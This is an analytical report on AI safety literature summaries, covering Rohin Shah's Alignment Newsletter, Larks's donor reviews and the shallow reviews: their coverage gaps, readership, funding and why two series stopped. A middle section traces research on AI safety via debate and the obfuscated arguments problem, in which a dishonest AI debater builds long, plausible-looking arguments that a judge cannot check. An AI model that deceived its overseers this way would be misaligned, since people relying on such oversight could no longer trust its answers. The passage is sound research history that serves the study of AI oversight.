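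The compiler answered that the imaginary MIRI papers shouldn't have qualified either, and that the only practical way to fix such inconsistencies was to leave out both kinds of paper. The compiler liked the idea of including less directly relevant papers if they were notable enough, but couldn't tell from the abstracts which ones were. Jacob's criticism of the list is persuasive. It also shows why volunteers without technical training would keep making the same mistake, since an organisation's name is much easier to check than the importance of a proof.

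The academic gap would be larger still if safety research were defined to include work that helps with safety without aiming to. *Unintentional AI safety research* argues for systematically searching mainstream AI research for such work, and reports that 15,920 people submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019. None of the four series could have searched that much research by hand.

Academics miss a lot of forum work in turn. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half the respondents said the Alignment Forum was their main place for sharing research. Some subjects that are popular on the forums barely appear at the big conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* finds nine papers on control in eight years, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The 2025 shallow review lists 22 outputs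 on control for one year. The conference figure may be a little low, because the language model assigned each paper only one subject and could have put some control papers under monitoring or safeguards.

The conferences accepted 27 papers on agent foundations, about one in a hundred of their safety papers, and Shah often skipped work on it in the Alignment Newsletter. Someone who followed both would therefore have seen little of it without also reading Larks or the forums themselves.

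The two groups sometimes look at the same research without recognising it. In 2021 Larks reviewed a paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues on learning safely by imitation. A post on the Alignment Forum explained that the paper was about mesa-optimisers, or inner optimisers. Larks noticed that "mesa" appeared nowhere in the paper and guessed that reviewers might have been the reason. Anyone who searched academic papers for the forum's word would have missed it.

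### Estimating the total from two lists

Two lists made by different people can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. If the first has A papers, the second has B and they share C, then:

**Estimated total = A × B ÷ C**

As an invented example, suppose that for one year Larks listed 100 technical papers, Shah summarised 60, and 30 papers were on both lists. Larks would have found half of the papers Shah summarised. If he also found half of all the papers that existed, the total would be 100 × 60 ÷ 30 = 200. The two lists together contain 130 different papers, so both men would have missed the other 70.

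The estimate assumes that a paper on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is doubtful here. Larks read Shah's newsletter and praised it highly, so he may have found papers there, and both of them followed the forums. When two people have similar tastes, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. For example, if the real total was 400 and half of the papers came from academics neither of them knew about, both lists would come entirely from the other 200 and could easily still share 30. The formula would again give 200, missing the academic half.

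Very different tastes have the opposite effect. Larks tagged only one item in his 2021 review as robustness, but it was one of the ML Safety Newsletter's main subjects. If lists of 100 and 60 papers shared only three because their authors specialised in different things, the formula would give an estimated total of 2,000.

Changed titles can also make the overlap look too small. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that the full text of 45 ICML 2026 papers couldn't be retrieved because their titles had changed so much between submission and final publication. In the first example, failing to match five of the 30 shared papers would raise the estimate from 200 to 240. A careful comparison would have to match papers by author and content as well as by title.

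### Gaps that several series share

None of the four series goes back before 2016, and Shah said in 2019 that his database had no content from before 2018. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* tried to include earlier work, but doing so thoroughly was too laborious, partly because organisations often had no complete records of what they had published.

Coverage of the last weeks of each year is probably thin as well. The compilers suspected that they were missing papers from 2020 because authors hadn't yet reported them to their organisations, and because review articles can't cite later work. Larks and the shallow reviewers also published around the end of the year they covered, so they probably missed some of the newest papers too. The compilers expected to fill in 2020 later, but annual reviews usually aren't updated after publication.

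The most serious gap the reviews share may be research by people with no connection to a safety organisation. Larks arranged most of his review by organisation and said he had less time for work by anyone else. That was a reasonable way to find papers when the field was small. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the researchers tracked, but only 150 of the 954 from 2026 did. The researchers think they missed about a tenth of the links to organisations. Even with those added, someone who started from a list of safety organisations would now miss about five papers in six. The 2025 shallow reviewers were less exposed to this problem because they also searched arXiv by keyword.

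The sixteen months when only the ML Safety Newsletter was running left a smaller gap in coverage than they would today. The three conferences accepted only 149 safety papers in 2022 and 2023 combined, less than a sixth of the number ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026, and the first shallow review later covered some of the work from 2023.

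## Who used the summaries, and did they help anyone find earlier work?

Most of the evidence about readers comes from Shah, who published figures for the Alignment Newsletter in 2019 and 2021. The figures give much more information about how many people received it than about what those people did with it.

### How many people read the Alignment Newsletter?

On 5 April 2019 the newsletter had 889 email subscribers, and just over half of them typically opened an issue. Two years later it had 2,443, and about 39 per cent opened one. The number of people opening an issue roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950, but the number who clicked on a link hardly changed. Roughly 90 to 130 people clicked in 2019 (10 to 15 per cent of subscribers) and roughly 100 in 2021 (4 per cent). This didn't worry Shah much, because he was explaining papers more fully and covering fewer of them, so readers had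 less need to click and fewer links to choose from.

An open rate is a poor measure of reading, since someone can open an email and close it at once. Early in the pandemic, Shah's open rate jumped between under 20 per cent and over 40 per cent, with nothing in between, and he did not know why. The figures also leave out people who read the newsletter on the forums or Twitter, or listened to the podcast.

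Shah estimated in 2019 that even if most technical, strategy and policy researchers in AI safety had subscribed, they would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. To find out who the others were, he picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He had met eight and heard of two more. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Three were students, three were interested in AI and existential risk, two were involved with AI start-ups, and six were researchers with no obvious public interest in the subject. He couldn't easily find the other five.

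Counting the first two groups as the field gives about a quarter of the sample, which scales up to a little over 200 subscribers. With only 25 names in the sample, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 80 to 400, so the result fits Shah's estimate but can't confirm it. Shah most wanted to know why people had subscribed, but he couldn't learn that from the sample and found it very hard to work out for anyone he didn't already know.

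A commenter tried to explain the total using surveys of effective altruists. They roughly estimated that 1,000 people were considering or pursuing a career in AI risk, enough to account for the whole list. Shah would have guessed 100 to 200 based on the people he met, but acknowledged that there might be a large group he never came across.

He was surprised that outsiders valued the newsletter, because he wrote for technical researchers and left much of their jargon unexplained. He thought he had probably overestimated how hard it was to follow, but also that subscribers might enjoy feeling part of an elite who understood the jargon. A second-year college student laughed at this and admitted, "that might be me at this point".

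### What did readers get from it?

Shah thought the newsletter's most important benefit was that researchers learned about parts of the field outside their own speciality. He also hoped that newcomers could build up their knowledge without a mentor, and that careful writing about current AI would improve the reputation of the field, of CHAI and of himself. He was fairly confident about the reputational benefits, but they alone wouldn't have justified his time. He was least certain about the benefit to researchers, and thought it entirely possible that the newsletter didn't broaden anyone's reading at all.

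Part of the trouble was that so few people commented. The silence could have meant that readers used the newsletter only as a reading list, that he was right, or that he was telling them what they already believed. He thought it most likely that he told readers things they hadn't known but agreed with on hearing them, and he suspected that people don't learn much that way. One regular commenter offered a more mundane explanation, which was that most subscribers read the email and would never see a comment on the forum, so writing one hardly seemed worthwhile. Thanks from researchers persuaded him that the newsletter was probably worth the effort, but by 2021 he was no more certain of its impact.

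The readers who replied to Shah's request for feedback mostly described keeping up with new work. One didn't know how else they would find all the relevant papers and posts. The student was learning by looking up whatever they didn't understand. Another reader, who wasn't yet seriously involved in AI research, planned to go back through the archives in a few years if that changed. Apart from Shah himself, this reader said most clearly that they wanted the newsletter as a record. But they hadn't yet used it that way, and the people who replied were probably keener than most readers.

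A layman who helped build infrastructure for researchers asked for a quarterly or annual digest, partly to see whether Shah still thought the same papers were important later. Shah liked the idea and considered writing one every 25 issues. He also suggested picking the most interesting papers from the annual literature review and looking up their summaries in his spreadsheet. That would have given the reader a second opinion about what mattered, and might have turned up agent foundations papers that Shah had never summarised.

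### Could the newsletter make researchers too sure of a mistake?

In an information cascade, people adopt a belief because others hold it, so their agreement looks like independent evidence when it isn't. Shah believed nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter. If he included a mistaken claim, researchers might all adopt it, notice that their colleagues believed it too, and become far too confident in it.

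He wasn't very worried. The newsletter covered so much that he doubted any single idea would stick with everybody, though the big ideas he repeated often might. His best example of these was his general opposition to the way Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought about AI safety. He had been expressing it for a year, and their approach still seemed quite common among researchers. He also doubted that experienced researchers would change their whole outlook just because others had.

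A commenter agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Shah kept his opinions separate from his summaries, so readers could see where he disagreed with a paper. The commenter also expected people in this field to be unusually alert to cascades. Shah replied that people know when they are reading journalism and still accept much of it uncritically. He worried most about researchers reading outside their own area, who would be less able to spot his mistakes. He thought that separating his opinions helped but might not be enough.

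The same commenter suggested that two contributors should give different opinions on the same paper. The newsletter came close to this in January 2021, when it printed two opinions on an essay about autonomous weapons. Nicholas, a contributor, agreed with two of the essay's three main arguments but doubted that all countries would ever sign a treaty. Shah liked the essay because it actually argued for working on the problem, but he remained quite uncertain. By then Shah was writing most of the newsletter himself, so second opinions can't have been common.

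Labelling opinions also does nothing about how papers are selected. If everyone relies on one person to find papers, they will all miss the same ones, and nobody will hear a colleague mention them. Shah's evidence about Bostrom and Yudkowsky is not relevant to this danger, and it concerns only one belief, which many researchers had formed before the newsletter existed.

### Donors and other readers of the reviews

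Larks wrote for donors, so the natural test of his work is whether it changed their giving. After the series ended, someone asked him about this, and he said some donors had told him they benefited or had made particular decisions, sometimes years later. They generally didn't say how much difference his work had made. The highlight for him was that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned it. Larks learned of this only long afterwards and didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

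These reports are evidence that donors read the reviews, but they don't establish how much the reviews changed donations, because a donor who found a review helpful might have supported the same organisation anyway. Larks couldn't learn much from forum votes either, since his posts scored well but so did many that had taken far less work.

Other writers used the reviews too. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Flint wrote that drawing general conclusions from a year of research, as Larks had, was much harder than summarising it. A later guide to the field's research groups, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, lists Larks's series among earlier overviews. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Leech and his co-author explained that, unlike "the late Larks reviews", theirs wasn't mainly meant to direct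 donations.

There is less evidence about the shallow reviews' own readers. The 2024 edition by technicalities and colleagues received 202 karma, LessWrong's measure of readers' votes, and 35 comments. Under the 2025 edition, one reader thanked Arb Research for a resource that helped them understand the layout of the field a little better every year. Across the three editions, several researchers posted corrections to what the reviews said about their work, so they had at least read those entries.

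### Following one idea: debate

AI safety via debate is a good test of whether the summaries help people find earlier work, because it is nearly as old as the Alignment Newsletter and ran into a serious problem. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then the OpenAI safety team, proposed it in May 2018 in *AI Safety via Debate*. They hoped that judging an argument between two AI systems would let a person correctly answer questions that would otherwise be too hard.

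Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents competed to convince a judge, a simple program that could see only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. It was harder to determine whether debate would work with human judges and real arguments.

That same month, Shah's newsletter highlighted a post by Vaniver, a forum user who had played several debate games online. Issue #86, in 2020, covered a report on debates between people. The researchers had found several ways for a dishonest debater to cheat, such as using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later, and had changed the rules to stop them. Shah said in a draft opinion posted under the report that it had made him more optimistic about debate. His draft summary also mentioned that a dishonest debater could still build an argument so complicated that neither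 side understood it well, and the honest debater wouldn't know how to refute it.

In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that when they asked people to debate physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument for a wrong answer in which each step looked probably correct. The honest debater knew that one of the steps must be wrong but couldn't say which. Honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest debater can claim that they too contain an error that is hard to find, so the judge may have no way to tell the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

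They illustrated it with a very large number that isn't prime. The honest debater cites a test which shows that the number has smaller factors but doesn't find them. The dishonest debater picks a value and claims that no prime factor is below it and none is above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which, and that is far harder than running the test. A judge could probably tell who is honest in this example because the two arguments look so different. The physics arguments were much harder to tell apart.

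This was a serious setback. Earlier theory had suggested that debaters might establish a claim even if the full argument was too large for anyone to check, because they would need to examine only the disputed parts. Barnes and Christiano now thought that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough to check for flaws or robust enough to survive a few, and that many important decisions couldn't be justified with such arguments.

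Shah covered the post within about two weeks, in issue #132, *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*. He explained the problem in a paragraph, listed four earlier problems with debate, and linked twice to issue #86, which explained how the researchers had dealt with them. He thought existing techniques for making AI systems robust might help, but said he was very confused and wanted to see more work. Anyone who found this entry could trace the idea back and see how his opinion had changed.

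However, the newsletter linked only from later entries to earlier ones. Someone who started at issue #86 would find the optimistic assessment but would not learn that the remaining problem had turned out to be common. They would have to search the database for "debate" to find the later entry. The newsletter also left out the discussion under the original post, where one reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments beforehand so that each could look for flaws in the other's. Barnes replied that this would work only for arguments short enough to write out, which gave up the original hope. The single comment under issue #132 on the Alignment Forum was about a different paper.

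Larks reviewed the same post in his 2021 edition. He described the problem correctly in four sentences and picked out what was new, that such arguments "can arise quite commonly". But he listed the post under OpenAI and, having no tag for debate, tagged it "Amplification", the name of a related proposal for splitting hard questions into easier ones. A reader searching for the word "debate" would still find it. Larks often directed readers to discussion of a paper, but he didn't here, and he didn't mention the earlier experiments that led to the result.

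Earlier work on debate is hardest to trace through the shallow reviews, which put debate in the graveyard in 2023 and still gave it no heading of its own in 2024. Debate also had newer names, including "scalable oversight", a broad term for ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, used that term in the title of a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He described two debaters trained to win a judge's confidence. For example, if the judge is 75 per cent sure that the first is right, the first gets a small reward and the second a small penalty. The talk credits Irving, Christiano, Amodei and Barnes, so anyone who heard it could find the earlier work, but someone searching titles for "debate" would miss the talk.

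The 2025 edition has an entry on debate. Its aim, on the website page *Make AI solve it*, rests on the idea that in the limit it is "easier to compellingly argue for true claims than for false claims". The obfuscated arguments problem is a reason to doubt this for debaters with limited computing power, but neither the aim nor the entry's theory of change mentions it. The theory of change doesn't mention debate either, and would suit many other ways of supervising a powerful system.

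The people named in the entry are a better guide to earlier work. Arb Research lists Shah, two other researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, but not Barnes or any of the three who proposed the idea. The institute's researchers had published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. They reproduced a figure from the 2018 paper, and their argument still needed a solution to obfuscated arguments. So the researchers working on debate still knew about the problem, but a newcomer would have to read their papers to learn of it.

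The new heading doesn't put all the work on debate in one place. Arb Research lists *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* under weak-to-strong generalization, a separate entry in the same part of the website, so a reader who opens only the debate entry may miss it.

Readers can also find related posts through LessWrong, which automatically lists later posts that link to an earlier one. The forum page for the 2018 paper lists four, including one about running a workshop on hostile disagreements. The post by Barnes and Christiano is missing, probably because it links to the paper itself rather than to the forum page. Shah's links were more useful because he had chosen them.

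### Did any summary prevent repeated work?

No documented case has surfaced of a researcher abandoning or changing a project because one of these summaries showed that someone had already done it, and there is no clear case of a researcher repeating work that a summary had covered. This is weak evidence that neither happened, because people rarely write about projects they decided not to start, and those who repeat work unknowingly don't know to report it.

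The closest thing to a success is a comment on the 2025 shallow review. A reader noticed that one line in the review, about training AI systems to reflect the rewards that drive human behaviour, raised much the same concern as a post about how living things keep their needs within a healthy range. The reader linked to the post so that others could compare them. The review helped the reader notice the connection, but it didn't save anyone effort, because both pieces of work already existed.

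There are clearer examples of people failing to find out what happened to earlier research. Owain Evans published an update on experiments by Ought, a research group that studied whether people could solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces. The experiments were meant to test whether debate and amplification could work. A reader later asked whether this was the final update, since the results seemed inconclusive and the promised further experiments hadn't appeared. The question was the only comment on the post, so nobody had answered it there.

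Larks's 2021 edition contained part of the answer. He reported that Ought had moved from these experiments to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. That would not have told the reader what Ought's results implied for the original idea, which was the more important part of the question.

Similarly, Barnes planned a separate post on how the obfuscated arguments problem affected amplification, but a reader who looked for it later couldn't find it. The reader asked whether the problem was the main reason interest in amplification had declined so much over three years. Shah had told his subscribers that the problem affected amplification too, but he couldn't report the conclusions of Barnes's post because it never appeared.

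Barnes and Christiano knew the problem's history without needing a summary. They wrote that Irving and others had raised it in general terms several years earlier, and Irving had commented on their draft. They linked to a Google document as a record of the earlier discussion, but a reader who tried to open it found it was private.

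## Why did two of the series stop, and what happened afterwards?

The last known issue of the Alignment Newsletter dates from July 2022, and by the end of August Larks had announced that he would write no more charity comparisons. Shah had grown tired of working on the newsletter, Larks later called writing the comparisons "somewhat painful", and neither could tell how much good he was doing.

### Fifteen hours an issue

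In April 2019 Shah estimated that each issue took about 15 hours of his time, plus two to five hours from his two contributors, Ngo and Hendrycks. His own time came to 700 to 800 hours over the first year. He would have spent about half of that reading and summarising papers anyway, for his own benefit. The newsletter added the other 300 to 400 hours, which he compared to the total time he had put into two of his research projects, including the papers, blog posts and talks.

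The hours he spent on each issue stayed about the same that year, but fewer of them went to reading he would have done anyway. At first he wanted to read a lot of papers, so the newsletter added only four or five hours to his week. By 2019 he was less keen to read so much, and it added eight to ten. His contributors took over some of the summaries, but the remaining ones had grown longer and used up the time this saved.

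A commenter on the one-year retrospective thought editing the newsletter could soon be a full-time job, and suggested a small publishing organisation funded by a grant or subscriptions. The commenter's model was Stratechery, a business newsletter said to earn over $1 million a year from readers paying $10 a month. If a tenth of Shah's 889 subscribers had paid that much, he would have received about $890 a month.

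Shah thought an organisation would take a lot to set up and bring little benefit. He expected the newsletter to double in length if he worked on it full-time, and he doubted that people would read most of it. He agreed with another commenter that an exhaustive public database would be valuable, but he suspected that a full-time researcher like him would do more good by doing research.

He also wrote that he might one day stop. He was committing to three months at a time, so if he decided to stop, he would keep writing for another three months and work out what should happen to the newsletter. But he didn't consider himself obliged to publish every week, and when he was short of time he let an issue come out late.

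### Why the extra writers didn't solve the problem

In the summer of 2019 Shah published only every two weeks. Two years later he had forgotten this, and worked it out only because he was puzzled that his third anniversary issue was #145 rather than #157.

Shah responded at the time by recruiting more writers. When CHAI announced the larger team that September, the newsletter also had a formal application process and standard procedures. With the extra writers, the newsletter became weekly again and Shah spent less time on it. He found the new writers even easier to train than he had expected.

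By 2021 nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but more than half had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote them only occasionally. Most of the recruits had written a fair number of good summaries before gradually stopping, whether or not they took the pay. Shah had expected to need replacements from time to time, but he decided not to look for them because the newsletter now covered less and was mainly about his own views. He would still accept anyone who promised to write about 20 summaries.

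Georg Arndt and Sawyer Bernath handled publishing and organisation. This can't have saved Shah much time, since he had estimated that the final steps of producing an issue took half an hour. Most of the 15 hours went into reading and writing, and by 2021 he was doing most of that again. Nobody else was writing enough to keep the newsletter going if he became too busy, and a newsletter about one person's views is hard to hand over.

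### The last three issues

Going by the dates of the audio edition, Shah published 27 issues at a fairly steady pace between April 2021 and 23 January 2022, or about one every eleven days. He then published nothing for more than five months. The Alignment Newsletter still had more than 2,600 subscribers during the break.

In issue #172, on 5 July, Shah apologised for the break. He said he had been very busy and "a bit tired of writing it". He intended to start again but couldn't promise weekly issues. This issue contained only news and job advertisements with deadlines that hadn't passed, without any research summaries. The first item was a request for readers to complete a survey on which resources helped them keep track of the alignment field.

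LessWrong readers were apparently glad to have him back. Issue #172 has 54 points in the Alignment Newsletter's index, more than any other issue since #69 in 2019.

Issue #173, a regular full issue, followed sixteen days later. One of its highlights was a DeepMind paper on how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger language model and more training data. Shah explained that a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model about 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much text. An earlier paper had implied a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. He thought the result should lead most people to expect powerful AI sooner, but found it harder to work out the effect on the biological anchors forecast he had covered in issue #121.

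Another paper in the issue, about language models that look up passages in a huge database, had come out in December 2021, so Shah was partly catching up on what he had missed. Much of the issue covered research from DeepMind, where he had worked since late 2020. In 2019 the commenter who proposed a publishing organisation had preferred an independent one, partly so that readers wouldn't worry about getting spin from DeepMind or another company. By 2022 Shah was telling readers that the newsletter gave his personal views, not DeepMind's.

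No announcement of the newsletter's closure has surfaced. In November 2025 its index still described it as a weekly publication. *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, came out almost eleven months after the last issue. It introduced Shah as the author of a newsletter in which he "regularly summarises" recent papers, and it included a sign-up link. Shah's plan for a three-month ending depended on him deciding to stop, and he may never have decided to.

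No later explanation from Shah has surfaced either, but the interview suggests why he might not have gone back to the newsletter. He was leading one of DeepMind's two safety teams, managing several people, advising on many projects, and trying to make alignment part of the company's main priorities. He told Wiblin and Harris that he expected to have most of his impact by advising an AI company, probably DeepMind, on how best to align its systems. If an issue still took 15 hours, it would have taken a large part of a working week.

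### Why Larks stopped

Larks had a full-time job outside the field. In the 2021 edition he apologised for cutting corners because of his work, other projects, "the miracle of life" and computer games. Collecting material left him too little time to analyse it, so he asked for a research assistant.

The next year, Larks announced in *Larks's shortform*, a thread of brief posts on the EA Forum, that after six years he intended to stop. He said he was telling people in case somebody wanted to take his place. The earliest dated reply in another copy of the thread, *Larks's Quick takes*, is from 31 August 2022, about six weeks after Shah's last issue.

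Larks later wrote in a comment that the review had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and that it was never clear to him how many people it helped. Shah had faced the same uncertainty, but he needed to read many of the papers for his own research. Larks was an investor whose only obvious practical use for the reading was deciding where to donate, and by 2021 he was giving his money to a fund that would choose for him.

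One person replying to the announcement asked whether Larks could continue with substantial help, such as a research assistant, because so few people investigated the whole field in depth. Another commenter argued that the review now mattered mainly because two large funders, Open Philanthropy and FTX, might read it and change their minds, and that small donors mattered less. Ozzie Gooen agreed that the review's benefit might be higher than ever, because there was so much more activity and so many more decisions to make, but pointed out that Larks's time had probably become more valuable too.

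The argument about large funders was reasonable, but acting on it would have made the job harder. Funders with their own staff can interview researchers and read unpublished plans, so an outsider would need to offer them careful analysis, which Larks was struggling to find time for. The argument also became somewhat weaker within months, when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, later told Larks he would be open to paying him a bounty for his past reviews, commissioning reports on 2022 and 2023, or both. No report for either year has surfaced, nor has any record of a payment. Larks could have used a commission to pay for an assistant, but he still wouldn't have known how many people he was helping.

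### The gap, month by month

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2022 | Alignment Newsletter #171 |
| 5 July 2022 | #172, with news and job advertisements only |
| 21 July 2022 | #173, the last known issue |
| August 2022 | Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland publish an overview of technical alignment |
| By 31 August 2022 | Larks announces that he is stopping |
| October 2022 | Apart Research begins its weekly ML Safety Updates |
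| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | The Center for AI Safety launches its non-technical AI Safety Newsletter |
| 27 November 2023 | The first shallow review appears |

Of the four series, only the ML Safety Newsletter continued throughout this period.

The first shallow review, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, ended the gap in publication but did not fully cover the work done during it. Larks's last edition stopped at 30 November 2021, and Shah published only two issues with research summaries in 2022. The review's entries list outputs from 2023, sometimes with older work added. The entry on testing safety methods on current models, for example, lists ten names for 2023 and one for 2022. So 2022 is probably the most thinly recorded year since Shah began his newsletter, especially for theoretical work, which the ML Safety Newsletter mostly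 left out.

The gap came at a bad time for newcomers. Shah told Wiblin and Harris that some colleagues at DeepMind had seen it as a place to do interesting machine learning and hadn't thought much about human-level AI. Now the prospect felt real to them, and they were somewhat more willing to listen to arguments about risk. Anxious employees were asking on the safety teams' internal channels what the company would do. They could ask Shah or his team, but outsiders who became interested at the same time could read only his old issues.

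### What partly filled it

The most substantial replacement, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, appeared before Larks announced that he was stopping. Larsen wrote about 85 per cent of it, mostly while he was in a training programme for new alignment researchers, and Lifland wrote the rest and helped to edit it. They spent about 75 hours on it, as long as Shah had needed for five issues. They explained what each group was trying to do and gave at least one opinion of their own on each approach, as Shah had done for papers. They also listed how many people worked on some projects, such as four to six on Team Shard, a group that had started that spring.

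The authors expected to make mistakes and hoped readers would correct them, and many did. David Krueger, who ran an alignment group at Cambridge, called the absence of academic groups like his "a pretty glaring oversight". Another commenter complained that the entry on DeepMind's alignment staff, more than 20 people with years of work behind them, was if anything slightly less detailed than the one on Team Shard. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, objected in a personal capacity that the overview had misdescribed what the centre's researchers think about transparency.

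Larsen added a disclaimer about the academics and tried to summarise some of their work. After about two hours of reading, he reported that he could quickly say what a paper did but struggled to work out why its authors thought it would help. A commenter had told him that people in AI safety should be able to work this out themselves, but if Larsen found it hard while writing a guide to the field, most of his readers probably would too.

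LessWrong's curators promoted the overview to more readers, noting that such roundups let people find out with little effort what everyone is working on. But it was a single survey, and it became dated. One reader suggested turning it into a living document that other people could add to. Almost two years after publication, another asked for an update, and a third had saved it to reread but worried that it might now be inaccurate.

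Other people tried to report new work as it came out. Quintin Pope apparently planned a weekly series, since the wiki page by Multicore and Shah lists his first roundup with "week 1" in its title. He devoted the fourth to inductive biases, the tendencies that make a neural network learn one solution when several would fit its training data.

Apart had reached issue 27 of its newsletter by about May 2023. That issue covered new ways of exploring the features inside a model and new models for analysing how training proceeds, along with jobs, courses, conferences and Apart's own research competitions. The newsletter was a fair substitute for Shah's for readers who wanted to know what had come out that week and how to get involved.

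Zvi Mowshowitz's blog also carries weekly AI updates, according to *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources*. He writes about AI in general, along with policy, medicine, education and games. A reader could follow the news through the blog, but would find it harder to look up a line of alignment research there.

### Who advises donors now?

Nobody seems to have taken up Larks's invitation to continue the review. Mowshowitz has come closest to replacing it for donors, with long posts about nonprofits in November 2024 and November 2025. He drew on his experience evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps distribute money from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He went through the organisations one by one, covering both policy and research groups.

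A donor can use these posts for the same purpose as Larks's comparison. Larks relied mainly on published papers, while Mowshowitz had seen what organisations told a funder about their plans and needs. Mowshowitz's evidence is more useful for judging what extra money would pay for, but less useful for checking what an organisation achieved with past funding.

Donors can also read the funds' own reports on their grants, but these can't replace an outside comparison. A fund can explain why it supported some projects, but it usually doesn't name the applicants it rejected, so readers can't compare the two groups. Funds also have an interest in looking competent. In 2021 Larks found the Long-Term Future Fund's public information badly out of date, and he could point this out because he didn't work for the fund.

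### What the field lost

No new issue has added summaries or opinions to the newsletter database since July 2022. Nobody has published a yearly comparison of all the main organisations' research against their budgets and reserves since Larks's 2021 edition. That edition was also the last to include the organisations' answers to Larks's questions about staff, money and whom else they would fund. Someone could still summarise the papers from 2022, but it would be much harder to find out what an organisation's staff thought of its rivals at the time.

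Mistakes can also stay in an archive that nobody maintains. In the podcast notes for issue #173, Shah writes that existing language models were "significantly overtrained", but the forum copy has "undertrained". "Undertrained" is correct, because the paper found that developers had been using too little text for models of that size. Someone apparently corrected only one copy, so anyone relying on the podcast notes will learn the opposite of the result.

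It is much less certain that the end of the two series harmed anyone. Researchers may have missed useful papers in 2022, and donors may have chosen worse organisations, but there is no direct evidence of either. Manifund's offer is evidence that at least one possible funder wanted more of Larks's reviews, but not that donors made worse decisions without them.

The harm may have been limited. Shah had already become more selective by 2021, and he thought his newsletter might never have widened anyone's reading. Researchers could still read the forums, and within months they had Pope's roundups and Apart's updates. Small donors had fewer choices to make, because much of the best research had moved to companies they couldn't fund. After FTX's bankruptcy, however, some organisations that had relied on its grants had to look for new donors, and the latest Larks review those donors could consult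 was almost a year old.

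## Can paid staff or language models keep such a record going?

In 2019 a reader suggested giving the Alignment Newsletter a full-time editor, preferably at a small independent organisation. *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* gives a rough idea of the cost. In it, Leech asked donors for $8,000 to pay for 80 hours of work, or $100 an hour. At that rate, Shah's work on the newsletter's first year would have cost $70,000 to $80,000. Charging a tenth of his subscribers $10 a month could have earned him about a seventh of that, so an independent newsletter would have needed a grant.

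Another reader wondered whether a company such as DeepMind or OpenAI already kept a database of safety research for its own staff, and doubted that it would share one. Shah was 95 per cent confident that nobody was doing this. He knew several people at each company and expected anyone with serious plans to talk to him first.

The first reader feared that a summary produced inside a laboratory would carry the laboratory's slant. This is hard to test, because much of the slant would be in what the writer left out. But in the 2025 shallow review, Arb Research makes statements that a laboratory's employee might hesitate to publish about a competitor. It lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and writes that Chinese AI companies often don't attempt to be safe.

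Someone who works at a laboratory can still run a useful newsletter. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and continues to write Import AI. In the summer of 2026 he reprinted an open letter warning that AI companies are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Readers who know where Clark works can take that into account, but they can't see which stories he passed over.

### Who paid for the shallow reviews?

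Leech and Stag wrote the 2023 edition without pay and failed to get funding for it afterwards. For 2024, Leech offered donors three versions. The $8,000 version would reuse the old categories and rely on readers' comments to correct mistakes. The team would check many more details and write more analysis for $13,000. The $17,000 version would also add a section on academic work and a polished report for policymakers.

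One donor chose to fund the cheapest version, expecting that it would contain more errors but that commenters would find most of them. The donor thought newcomers would benefit mainly from a list of research areas and key links, and much less from the reviewers' opinions unless the reviewers had excellent taste. Leech similarly guessed that about half the value of the first edition came from having all the links in one place.

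The money came quickly. Leech had raised about $10,000 when Open Philanthropy came across the project, and Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research shallow review of AI safety research* records a further grant of $5,000. A private donor then offered to cover the rest, and Leech asked people to stop sending money. Another $10,000 went partly towards the 2025 edition. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded that edition, but Arb Research doesn't give the amount. At the 2024 rate, two hours on each of about 70 agendas would have cost $14,000, not counting time spent collecting links, writing software or editing.

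These sums are small for a field with funders of this size, so money probably isn't the main obstacle to an annual list. The arrangement creates another possible bias, because Coefficient Giving also pays for some of the research in the review. For example, Arb Research lists it as a funder of unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. There is no sign that this affected the entries, and readers can see the overlap.

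The next edition also has funding. Leech wrote in a comment on Manifund that he was providing all of it and that Stephen McAleese and the rest of the team had done most of the work on past editions. He disclosed that he had run those editions himself and said that neither he nor Arb would take any of the money.

### What did the language models do in 2025?

Leech and co-authors explain their process in Shallow Review's *Methodology*. It went roughly like this:

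1. The team began collecting links by hand, and automated some of the work when the list grew too fast.
2. Software gathered more links from arXiv, the forums and other people's lists, and a language model searched some of the pages.
3. A model extracted basic information about each item, the kind of detail that goes into a catalogue.
4. A model filtered out links that seemed irrelevant and provisionally assigned the others to agendas.
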